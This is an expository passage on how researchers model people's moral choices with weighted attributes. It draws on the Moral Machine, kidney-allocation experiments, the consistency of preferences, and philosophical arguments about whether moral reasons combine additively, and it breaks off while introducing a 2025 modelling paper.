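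Random error can produce the same pattern, however. Suppose that people's values and politics correlate at 0.5 and never change, and that two successive surveys measure politics perfectly but values with a reliability of only 0.6. In a standard analysis that adjusts for the first values score, politics in the first survey will seem to influence the values score in the second, with a coefficient of 0.18. Values will seem to have no influence on later politics. Neither has affected the other, but politics helps to predict the second values score because it carries information about people's values that the first questionnaire missed. Since people tend to report their ideology more consistently than their moral foundations, conclusions about cause depend heavily on how well an analysis corrects for error.

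Intuitions could also steer people toward a political side in childhood or adolescence, and that side could then shape their answers as adults. Surveys of adults would detect only the later influence. If that influence is strong, it affects what the scores measure. An authority score that rises because someone has joined a conservative party still has the expected correlations with other measures and still predicts votes. But by Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the rise measures respect for authority only if joining the party changed that respect, not just the person's answers.

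## How well do a few attributes predict people's moral choices?

Questionnaires about general values predict particular choices poorly. In choice experiments, people repeatedly choose between two invented options, and researchers infer from those choices how much weight people give each attribute, without asking them how important it is.

Suppose someone must decide which of two patients gets a kidney. Patient A would gain 15 years of life and has no children, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two children. If the person's weights are 0.1 for each year and 0.4 for each child, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.8. An additive model on its own would predict that B always gets the kidney. Real people are less consistent, so researchers turn the difference between the scores into a probability. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use the standard logistic formula,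 a version of the Bradley-Terry model from 1952:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

P(A) is the probability of choosing A, A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' levels on the first attribute, and β₁ is its weight. In the example, the right side is 0.1 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3. The odds of choosing A are therefore e^−0.3, or 0.74 to 1, and the probability is 0.43.

The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, in which one child counts as much as four years of life. The size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses. If both weights doubled, the trade-off would stay the same, but the probability of choosing A would fall to 0.35. Someone who cares deeply about both attributes but answers erratically will therefore get small weights.

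### The Moral Machine

The largest moral choice experiment is a website where visitors decide which of two groups of characters should die when a driverless car's brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session, two for each of six attributes of the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one entirely random. The other three attributes were whether the car would have to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

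The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Each age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and the younger group's probability of being spared was 0.49 higher, which means visitors spared it about 75% of the time. The other preferences, from strongest to weakest, were for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for keeping the car on its course. For keeping the car on its course, the difference in probability was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

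Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America, France and some countries influenced by France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also showed a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

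Splitting the 492,921 visitors who described themselves in a survey by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. But the visitors chose to take part and do not represent their countries. Their answers also do not establish what cars should do. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

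### What an average effect means

The figures of 0.49 and 0.06 are average marginal component effects, a measure that Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes. Researchers hold the other attributes fixed and average over all their combinations. Because the experiment assigns attributes at random, researchers can estimate the effect without assuming that people choose by adding up the attributes.

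The drawback is that the average depends on which combinations of attributes people saw. Suppose being young raises a pedestrian's chance of being spared by 0.6 if the pedestrian is crossing legally but by only 0.2 if not. The average effect of youth is then 0.40 in an experiment where half of the crossings are legal and 0.56 in one where 90% are, even though people's values are the same in both.

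The size of an effect also depends on which groups are paired. Awad and colleagues calculated that five of their effects, including age and gender, would halve if the website paired similar groups as often as different ones. In a dilemma between two groups of children, age can't affect the choice, so each group survives half the time on average, which pulls the overall difference toward zero.

An average effect can also have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) explains that this can happen because the measure combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer to save passengers, so being a pedestrian lowers the chance that they spare someone by 0.1. The other 40% strongly prefer to save pedestrians, so for them it raises the chance by 0.5. The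 average effect is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 in favor of pedestrians, although most people prefer to save passengers.

For similar reasons, an effect near zero doesn't show that people ignore an attribute. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an immigration experiment in which an applicant's country of origin made little difference on average. But compared with less ethnocentric respondents, more ethnocentric respondents seemed to prefer some countries over others.

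Youth had an effect eight times as large as staying on course, but this doesn't mean that people would trade one for the other at a rate of eight to one. To predict choices between options that differ in several ways, researchers need a model that combines the attributes.

### Eight kidney patients and three weights

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Richard Kim and colleagues describe the options in a dilemma by abstract moral dimensions and infer how much weight each person gives each dimension. They estimate the individual's and the group's weights together, so the estimate for someone who has answered only a few questions stays close to the group's. As the person answers more questions, the estimate depends more on their own answers. In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a voting system that uses models trained on people's past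 choices to predict their votes on a new dilemma.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues applied the approach to kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. Committees often set the weights that determine which patients take priority, but Freedman and colleagues tried to derive them from public judgments.

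The researchers first asked 100 people what a policy for allocating kidneys ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, though the question had given it as an example. Health-related behavior came up 53 times, general health 44 times, and dependents, the next most common answer, 18 times. The researchers kept the first three and gave each two levels. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These levels combine into eight types of patient, and 289 other people judged all 28 possible pairs.

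Freedman and colleagues scored the patients in two ways. One method gave each type its own score, whatever its attributes. The other built the score from three attribute weights. In both, the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ),

where p is the patient's score. This is the same formula as before if p is e raised to the power of the additive total, so that adding weights becomes multiplying scores. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and past skin cancer by 0.291.

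| Patient | Type's own score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, drank heavily, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, rarely drank, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 |
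| 70, drank heavily, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The published table lists the attribute scores in an order that no three weights could produce. Several other orders would be consistent with multiplying the weights. The table above uses the one that matches people's choices, in which age mattered most and past cancer least. In that order, the three weights rank all eight patient types the same way as the separate scores do, and produce scores close to them. This suggests that an additive model can summarize the group's choices among these patients. It doesn't show how people would treat a 50-year-old, or whether any one person's choices are additive.

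Freedman and colleagues simulated a kidney exchange that used each patient type's own score only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of people a kidney. Without the scores, the exchange matched about 62% of patients of every type. With them, it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers that kept the types in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), and the matches hardly changed.

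The size of the scores would matter if an exchange used them to decide between one patient and several. One patient of the top type, with a score of 1, would outrank four of the next type, who score 0.236 each and 0.94 together. No participant had made such a judgment. The gap between 1 and 0.236 shows how reliably people choose the healthier patient. Freedman and colleagues caution that it doesn't mean saving that patient is four times as important.

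### Why a wrong model can predict well

The exact weights in a weighted sum often make little difference to how well it predicts. In 1979 Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that used weighted sums to predict outcomes like students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. Sums with equal weights often predicted better than experts and nearly as well as sums with the best possible weights. Even random weights worked surprisingly well if each had the right sign.

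The kidney data show why. Simply counting each patient's disadvantages, without the three weights, puts 22 of the 28 pairs in the same order as the fitted scores and leaves the other six tied. If every attribute has a clearly better and a clearly worse value, most reasonable weights will favor the option with more advantages. The exact weights matter only in closer conflicts, such as a healthy 70-year-old against a 30-year-old who drank heavily, which are also the choices people are likely to argue about.

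A weighted sum can predict all of a person's choices even if the person never adds the attributes together. Suppose someone follows a lexicographic rule, comparing age first, then drinking, then cancer. An additive model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 predicts all 28 of this person's choices. But the person would never let drinking and cancer together outweigh age, however bad they were, so the model could be wrong about a new case with much heavier drinking.

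If a model with certain weights predicts someone's choices, we can conclude that the person chooses as if using those weights, at least in similar cases. Saying that people "have" the weights is a stronger claim, because it implies that something in their thinking corresponds to the weights and would produce the same trade-offs when the options or the questions change.

People's own accounts give mixed support to the idea that they rely on a few attributes. In a study of kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rate how much each attribute had influenced them. Judging by their choices, those with the most stable answers seemed to rely on only a few attributes, but they reported that more had mattered. They may have misjudged their own reasoning, or they may have considered attributes that rarely changed their decision. Interviews can reveal steps of reasoning that a weighted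 sum leaves out, but people can be wrong about why they chose.

### How much of the predictable variation does a model capture?

A model that predicts 74% of choices correctly may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how predictable the choices are. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, published in revised form in 2022, propose a measure that takes this into account. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieves:

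completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

If guessing is wrong 50% of the time, an additive model 26% and the best flexible model 22%, then the additive model reduces error by 24 percentage points and the flexible model by 28. The additive model's completeness is therefore 24/28, or 86%.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, although its predictions were often far off. The best model they tested of how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete. Low completeness suggests that researchers could predict better from the same attributes with a better rule. When completeness is high but the errors are still large, they need new attributes.

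*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives figures from which we can calculate the completeness of models of the Moral Machine data. The researchers fitted their models to 80% of about 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians and tested them on the rest. Their main additive model had 22 weights: one for each of 20 kinds of character, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network, a flexible model with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers.

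| Model | Correct predictions | Completeness against the network |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 0% |
| Swerving and crossing signals only | 63.0% | 49% |
| Characters only | 71.9% | 82% |
| Characters, swerving and signals | 75.6% | 96% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 100% |

The network might have missed some predictable variation, which would make 96% too high. Agrawal and colleagues estimated a rough upper limit on accuracy by predicting each choice from the majority answer to the same dilemma. These predictions were right 80.4% of the time, and by that standard the additive model is 84% complete. But the majority answers were calculated from the same choices they were used to predict, which inflates their accuracy. The true completeness should therefore lie between 84% and 96%.

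Simple addition works well on average, but the model made large errors in some kinds of dilemma because attributes interacted. One example is the choice between saving humans who are crossing illegally and saving animals. Such dilemmas are too few to lower the model's overall accuracy much.

A model can also score high on completeness just because it is flexible. If we gave every dilemma its own adjustable number, the model could fit almost any pattern of answers, and we would learn nothing from its success about how people combine attributes. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, the extent to which a model rules out patterns that people could have shown but did not. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes the test as fitting the model to made-up data. A good model should fit real choices well and most made-up ones badly.

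The measure described so far also scores a model by its best-fitting weights, even if researchers found them only after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends it to theories that specify in advance how likely different weights are. Such a theory scores lower if it also allows many weights that fit badly. By this standard, "people weigh need and merit" is a much weaker theory than "most people give need about twice the weight of merit", even though both could have the same fitted weights.

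Finally, completeness covers only variation that someone could predict from the attributes in the experiment. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, and none of the characters were their friends or relatives. A model could be 100% complete on these dilemmas and still fail to predict people's choices on a real road, where outcomes are uncertain.

### How consistent are people?

Agrawal and colleagues used one set of weights for everyone, so when two people answer the same dilemma differently, their model must be wrong about one of them. Separate weights for each person can remove that error, but no model can fully predict someone who answers the same question differently on different days. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy possible given this inconsistency, and researchers can estimate it only by asking the same person the same question more than once.

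In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how consistently people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session with the layout changed. The researchers analyzed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, all of whom had given at least 300 answers. For each repeated pair, they counted how often a person departed from their usual answer.

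On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people changed their answers about 1% of the time or less. On the four pairs that divided participants most, people changed their answers an average of 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and eight attributes, including years of life gained, dependents, past crimes and time on the waiting list. They analyzed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and least often when nearly all the attributes favored the same patient.

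If someone gives their usual answer to a difficult pair 86% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 14% of the time. The true ceiling on accuracy may be slightly lower than 86%, because this measure makes undecided people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered the same pair ten times by tossing a coin would appear, on average, to give a "usual" answer 62% of the time. The ceiling also depends on the mix of questions, and would be 92.5% if people gave their usual answer 99% of the time on half the pairs and 86% of the time on the other half.

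The ceiling can change how complete a model looks. In the earlier example, the additive model was wrong 26% of the time and the best flexible model 22%. Suppose that asking people the same questions again shows that their own inconsistency accounts for an error of only 14%. The additive model then achieves 24 of the 36 percentage points of possible improvement, or 67%, instead of 86%. A better model could in principle close the gap between 22% and 14%, but researchers might need separate weights for each person, more answers, or attributes that they left out.

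Individual differences explain part of that gap. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each person's answers and compared them with a language model trained on everyone's answers. The language model made more errors, whether a person's answers were stable or unstable.

### Noise or a change of mind?

Inconsistent answers could be mistakes, or people could be revising their values. Boerstler and colleagues found little sign of carelessness. In their second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave the usual answer.

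The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's fitted weights to score the two patients and found that answers to the divisive pairs were more stable when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This is some evidence that the weights reflect something real in how people decide. It also makes the weights harder to estimate, because people answer least reliably in the close cases, which are the most informative about their weights.

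Keswani and colleagues found the same link with difficulty and concluded that the changes were more than random noise. But the logistic formula predicts this link even if people's values don't change. When two patients' scores are equal, it gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen, so a person with fixed weights will often switch. Some people may also be indifferent between the two patients and pick either one, so their answers can change while their attitude stays the same.

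Changes in the fitted weights are a better test. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed on about 74%. For a simulated person who always followed the same rule, models from different sessions agreed on 88%, so 60 answers are too few to determine even perfectly consistent preferences exactly. The gap between 88% and 80% suggests that real people either answered with some randomness or changed how they decided. The small gap between 80% and 74% is less informative than it looks, because the models trained on all sessions contained less random error.

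Keswani and colleagues also found that models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Pure noise should not depend on the time between sessions, so this suggests some real change, though fatigue building up over the five sessions could also explain it.

People with stable answers increasingly relied on the one attribute that mattered most to them. They may have worked out their priorities through practice, or grown tired and simplified the task. Among the 153 people with both unstable answers and unstable models, the importance of the attributes shifted considerably from session to session. Models trained on these people's own answers became less accurate over time in most tests, and their error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher than those of models for the most stable group.

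Comparing repeats within a session to repeats several days apart would help separate the explanations, since few people revise their values in 20 minutes. But even a lasting change could come from either reflection or boredom. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. They conclude that choices alone rarely show which has occurred and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

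## What happens when one attribute changes the weight of another?

An additive model gives each attribute one fixed weight, so a given amount of harm makes every act worse by the same amount. But many people think harm counts for less in some situations, such as self-defense, which means that harm and self-defense interact. Some interactions come only from the scale on which people report their judgments, and changing the scale removes them, but others remain on every scale.

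### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Suppose people rate how wrong it is to damage a neighbor's property. The damage is either small or large, and the person who causes it acts either carelessly or deliberately.

| | Careless | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Small damage** | 1 | 2 |
| **Large damage** | 2 | 4 |

Going from small to large damage adds 1 point to the rating when the act is careless and 2 points when it is deliberate. This is evidence of an interaction only if the step from 2 to 4 on the rating scale is twice as large as the step from 1 to 2. Large damage doubles the rating, and so does acting deliberately. If we take logarithms to base 2, the four ratings become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and each attribute adds 1. The logarithms rank the four acts in the same order as the ratings but show no interaction.

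Percentages in choice experiments raise the same problem. Suppose an attribute adds 1.5 to the log odds of choosing a patient. That raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 82%, and an 88% chance to 97%. The attribute adds 32 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second, although its weight in the logistic formula is the same.

No change of scale helps with the next table, in which people rate how wrong it is to hit someone.

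| | Ordinary case | Self-defense |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | 0 | 0 |
| **Harm** | 8 | 1 |

Suppose a rescaling f preserves the order of the ratings and makes the table additive. Harm must then add the same amount in both columns, so f(8) − f(0) = f(1) − f(0), which means f(8) = f(1). But preserving order requires f(8) > f(1), so no such rescaling exists.

No rescaling can remove the interaction between harm and self-defense, because self-defense matters only when there is harm. In a two-by-two table, rescaling can remove an interaction unless one attribute has no effect at some level of the other, or its effect reverses between levels.

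Small differences in ratings can change the test's result. Suppose people rate a harmless blow in self-defense at −0.1 instead of 0, meaning that it is very slightly less wrong than a harmless blow in an ordinary case. If we recode −0.1 as −7 and leave the other ratings alone, harm adds 8 points in both columns, so the ratings fit an additive model. But this recoding makes a difference that people barely noticed, and that might be a rating error, almost as large as the difference between harming someone and not harming them.

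### Kagan's argument against contrast cases

Moral philosophers often test whether an attribute matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. In 1975 James Rachels used this method on the difference between killing and letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

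1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets someone die.
2. Smith's conduct is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
4. Therefore, the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) attacked the third premise in *The additive fallacy*, arguing that it assumes the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. On that assumption, a factor that makes no difference in the bath example can't make one anywhere else.

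The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two of Kagan's objections. The first is that someone could describe another pair of cases, matched just as carefully, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. By the same reasoning, that pair would prove that killing is worse in itself. The method would then prove a contradiction, so it must be invalid. Kagan also asked why the factors should be added when they could be multiplied or combined by some other function.

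The third premise can still hold when factors multiply. If killing always made an act twice as bad as letting die, it would make a difference in every pair of bad acts, and taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum. The premise fails only if a factor sometimes makes no difference, for instance because something else multiplies its effect by zero. Kagan therefore needs a non-removable interaction, like the one in the table on self-defense.

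Other critics reject the earlier premises. Scott Hill denies that the cases are properly matched, because Jones can choose between killing and letting die, while Smith cannot merely let his cousin die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. Kamm also agrees with Kagan that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

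In his reply, Warren Quinn distinguishes how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when unjustified, which a single "wrongness" score would combine. He thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. He draws an analogy with the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override that right more easily than other citizens can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. An attribute may therefore have a constant effect on how much justification an act needs but a variable effect on how much blame it deserves. Researchers could find different interactions in the same cases depending on whether they ask "how wrong was this?" or "was this permissible?"

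### Holism about reasons

In the table on self-defense, harm always counts against an act. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to them. Then you learn that they stole it from a library. On Dancy's view, having borrowed the book from them is no longer a reason to give it back to them.

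In *Particularists' Reasons for Action*, Lechler quotes a precise version of the thesis, which philosophers call holism about reasons. In this version, any feature that gives a reason for or against acting in one possible context gives the opposite reason, or none, in some other possible context. Utilitarians reject this because they hold that causing pleasure always counts in favor of an act and causing pain always counts against it.

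Holism is a weaker objection to attribute models than it sounds. It is the view that a feature's effect changes in some possible context, but that context may never arise where the model is used. If more years of life always count in favor of a kidney patient in the cases a hospital sees, the hospital can safely give years of life a positive weight, even if there are conceivable exceptions.

Dancy and other moral particularists combine holism with a second thesis, that no finite rule specifies how the reasons in a case determine the verdict. This thesis would exclude every finite rule, whether additive or not. Lechler gives the example of a rule that adds the strengths of two reasons, but subtracts 500 if the first has a strength of exactly 10. The rule is bizarre and far from additive, but it is two lines long and a computer could apply it.

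Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, argues that the two theses undermine each other. He describes a framework with three levels: ordinary facts about an act, the reasons those facts provide, and the overall verdict that the act is right or wrong. He thinks that if no finite rule connects the facts to the reasons, and none connects the reasons to the verdict, it is no longer clear what calling something a reason means. Measuring attributes raises a similar problem. If a high score on "loyalty" could count for or against any choice depending on everything else in the case, we could learn nothing about the person from the score.

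### Redescribing the attributes

Defenders of addition can reply that the attributes were badly chosen. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, tests this reply with a bomb controlled by switches in London and Chicago. The bomb explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions, and both are now up. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one switch. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards.

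Keeling scores each factor as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. We should panic exactly when the weighted sum is zero or more. If both villains succeed, the sum must be negative, so w₁ + w₂ < 0. If neither succeeds, it must also be negative, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights satisfy both. The defender can answer that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, not that a villain got past the guards. If that is the only attribute, there is no interaction to explain.

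Keeling accepts this answer as reasonable but raises a problem that it doesn't solve. Suppose we ought to evacuate a building if there is a fire or a gas leak, and ought to operate on a patient only if the patient consents and will benefit. In each decision, the total is w₁ − w₂ with only the first factor present and −w₁ + w₂ with only the second. One total is the negative of the other, so they can't both be positive or both be negative, though both can be zero. If a total of zero is enough to act, the model gets the evacuation right but also implies that we should operate on a patient who consents and won't benefit. If zero isn't enough, the model gets the operation right but implies that we shouldn't evacuate when there is a fire but no gas leak.

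Statisticians avoid this problem by adding a constant to the sum, which sets a lower threshold for evacuating than for operating. In a theory of reasons, the constant would need an interpretation, perhaps as a standing reason against operating on people. A constant would not help with the two villains. It would have to be negative to prevent panic when neither or both succeed, and at least zero to allow panic when one does.

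If we can use as many attributes as we like, we can always make value additive again by redescribing the attributes. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a view associated with Kant, that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Because the effect of happiness reverses, no rescaling can make value the sum of a term for virtue and a term for happiness. Brown instead divides each situation into different parts, described by "or" statements. The numbers below are an invented example of his method.

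| Statement | Value if true |
|---|---|
| The person is vicious or unhappy | −2 |
| The person is vicious or happy | 0 |
| The person is virtuous or happy | 1 |
| The person is virtuous or unhappy | 2 |

Exactly three of these statements are true of any given person. A virtuous, happy person gets 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while a virtuous, unhappy one gets −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. A vicious person gets 0 if unhappy and −1 if happy. Each total is now a simple sum, and happiness still lowers the total for a vicious person, as the Kantian view requires.

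But the new description uses four numbers for four kinds of situation. Brown shows that his method always needs as many basic parts as there are complete situations. He concludes that additivity places almost no limits on how we may value complete situations described in this way. The method doesn't help someone hoping to summarize values with a few attributes, because a list of every situation with its value would be just as short.

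A more useful redescription replaces several attributes with one that already takes the context into account. "Deserved happiness" could replace virtue and happiness, and "unjustified harm" could replace harm and self-defense. The model becomes short and additive again, but whoever scores a case now has to decide whether the happiness is deserved or the harm justified. Two people who disagree about self-defense would give the same act different scores for unjustified harm, and their disagreement would look like a measurement error.

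### Basic reasons and conditions

Another defense holds that a few basic reasons have fixed weights, and that other considerations matter only because of them. In the stolen book case, the basic reason might be to let owners have their property back. Having borrowed a book from someone is then a reason to return it to them only if they own it. Ownership determines whether the borrowing counts as a reason, but it doesn't change the weight of the basic reason.

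In many everyday cases, an attribute counts only under certain conditions, and a model can include those conditions. A promise might count only if nobody obtained it by fraud, and consent only if the person understood the procedure. Holists reply that the conditions can have conditions of their own, so nobody could complete the list. Even if they are right about morality as a whole, a model for one kind of decision may need only a few conditions.

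It is harder to tell a basic reason from a derived one without assuming the answer. If theorists call a reason derived whenever it doesn't combine additively with other reasons, no case could count against their view. The defense becomes testable if they first name the basic reasons and conditions, then check them against cases they have not yet considered.

### Adding, averaging and multiplying in judgments of blame

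The psychologist Norman Anderson studied whether people make moral judgments additively, which is a separate question from whether morality itself is additive. He called this research program moral algebra. In a typical experiment, people read stories about someone who caused damage and rated how much blame or punishment that person deserved. The stories combined every level of intent with every level of damage.

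Anderson plotted the ratings with one line for each level of intent. The lines are parallel if people add the two attributes and spread out like a fan if they multiply them. He found that the lines spread out in some other tasks, such as predicting someone's performance from their ability and motivation. For blame, he usually found nearly parallel lines, and he summarized the rule as responsibility plus consequences.

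Averaging the attributes with constant weights would also produce parallel lines. To separate averaging from adding, researchers vary how much information people get. Suppose a judge knows that someone did a very bad thing, worth −8, and then learns that they also did a mildly bad one, worth −2. Adding gives −10, while averaging gives −5, so a judge who averages thinks better of the offender after learning of the second offense. Anderson found this pattern often enough, especially in judgments of personality, to prefer averaging as the general rule.

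In an averaging model, attributes interact because each one's share of the total weight depends on what else people know. If intent and damage each have a weight of 2, each determines half of the judgment. If people also learn about the offender's remorse, with a weight of 1, the shares of intent and damage each fall to two fifths. Shares measured with a two-attribute questionnaire may therefore be wrong for a case file with ten attributes.

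Some judgments fit neither rule. Michael Birnbaum reported in 1973 that people judged someone who had done several things mostly by the worst of them, and that good deeds did little to make up for it. Manuel Leon reported in 1984 that some mothers judging a child's misbehavior added intent and damage, while others ignored the amount of damage when it was accidental. Ignoring damage only in accidents creates a non-removable interaction between intent and damage, like the one between harm and self-defense. Averaging all the mothers' ratings would have produced a pattern that described neither group.

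Parallel lines are also not enough to show that people add. Anderson treated them as evidence both that people add and that the rating scale has equal steps. Critics such as Birnbaum replied that multiplying can also produce parallel lines if the scale is uneven, since a logarithmic scale turns a product into a sum.

### Finding interactions in millions of choices

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used a neural network to look for interactions that their additive model of Moral Machine choices had missed. The additive model's largest errors are a poor guide to these interactions. If the model correctly predicts that 75% of people will save a certain group, each choice by the other 25% still looks like a large error. With millions of choices spread over a huge number of dilemmas, most large errors are of this kind.

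They therefore compared the simple model's predictions with the network's. Both are probabilities, so the difference contains much less of the randomness in individual answers. The researchers looked for a pattern in the largest differences, added it to the simple model and repeated the comparison. They called the method scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

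The researchers found, for example, that people's usual preference for humans over animals was much weaker when the human was a criminal, and that people judged adults more harshly than children for crossing illegally. They confirmed their findings in new experiments, so these patterns are unlikely to be flukes of one dataset.

The network's accuracy is only 1.2 percentage points higher than the additive model's, but that amounts to about 36,000 of the roughly three million test choices. A carmaker would learn little from the overall accuracy about how the model handles cases where a child steps into the road illegally.

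### What people say about their own rules

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each participant imagined serving on a hospital committee, discussed which facts about patients matter, and explained their choices in three comparisons. The patients differed in up to six attributes, including years of life gained, dependents and years on the waiting list.

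Half of the participants applied a threshold to an attribute or treated it nonlinearly in some other way. Three of them considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a patient with two children had no advantage over a patient with one. The interviewers had told participants that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some participants gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range.

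These thresholds are not interactions, because the model stays additive once we rescore the attribute. If someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents, for example, we can score none as 0 and one or more as 1, then add that score to the others as before.

Other answers did describe interactions. Two participants said a patient's children matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough to have young children. Another participant valued waiting time but thought a new patient with a year to live should come before someone who had waited ten years with less need. An additive model might fit that judgment by giving need a large weight, but it would then have to use the same weight in every other comparison.

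A third kind of answer is harder to model because the weight of an attribute depended on the other patient in the comparison. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second because the patients there were closer on the other attributes. At least seven participants dismissed small differences. If people really choose this way, no model that scores each patient separately can reproduce all their choices, and their preferences can form the kind of cycle that arises when a medic treats small differences in need as ties.

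Yet when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing and adding the attributes came closest to what they did, though none of them could give precise weights. People could say this and still use thresholds if they think of weighing as an ideal and use thresholds to make it manageable. The interviewers chose two of the comparisons because earlier participants had often changed their minds about them, so thresholds and tie-breakers may be less common in easy cases.

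### Models that allow for interactions

The simplest repair is an interaction term, which multiplies two attributes and gives the product its own weight. If h is 1 when there is harm and s is 1 in self-defense, then

wrongness = 8h − 7hs

reproduces all four ratings in the table on self-defense. The product term in a multiplicative utility function works the same way.

A separate curve for each attribute is enough to handle a threshold or diminishing returns. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. It replaces each weighted score with a function of that score and adds up the functions.

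A rule list considers attributes in order instead of adding them up. For example, it might choose the patient who has dependents, or if both do, the one who would gain more years of life, and if that is also a tie, the one who has waited longer. Such lists resemble how people explain their decisions, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that they can cover every situation without an impractical number of rules, and each person would need a different list.

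Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, combined curves with a limited kind of interaction. They started from conditions on how someone chooses between two options:

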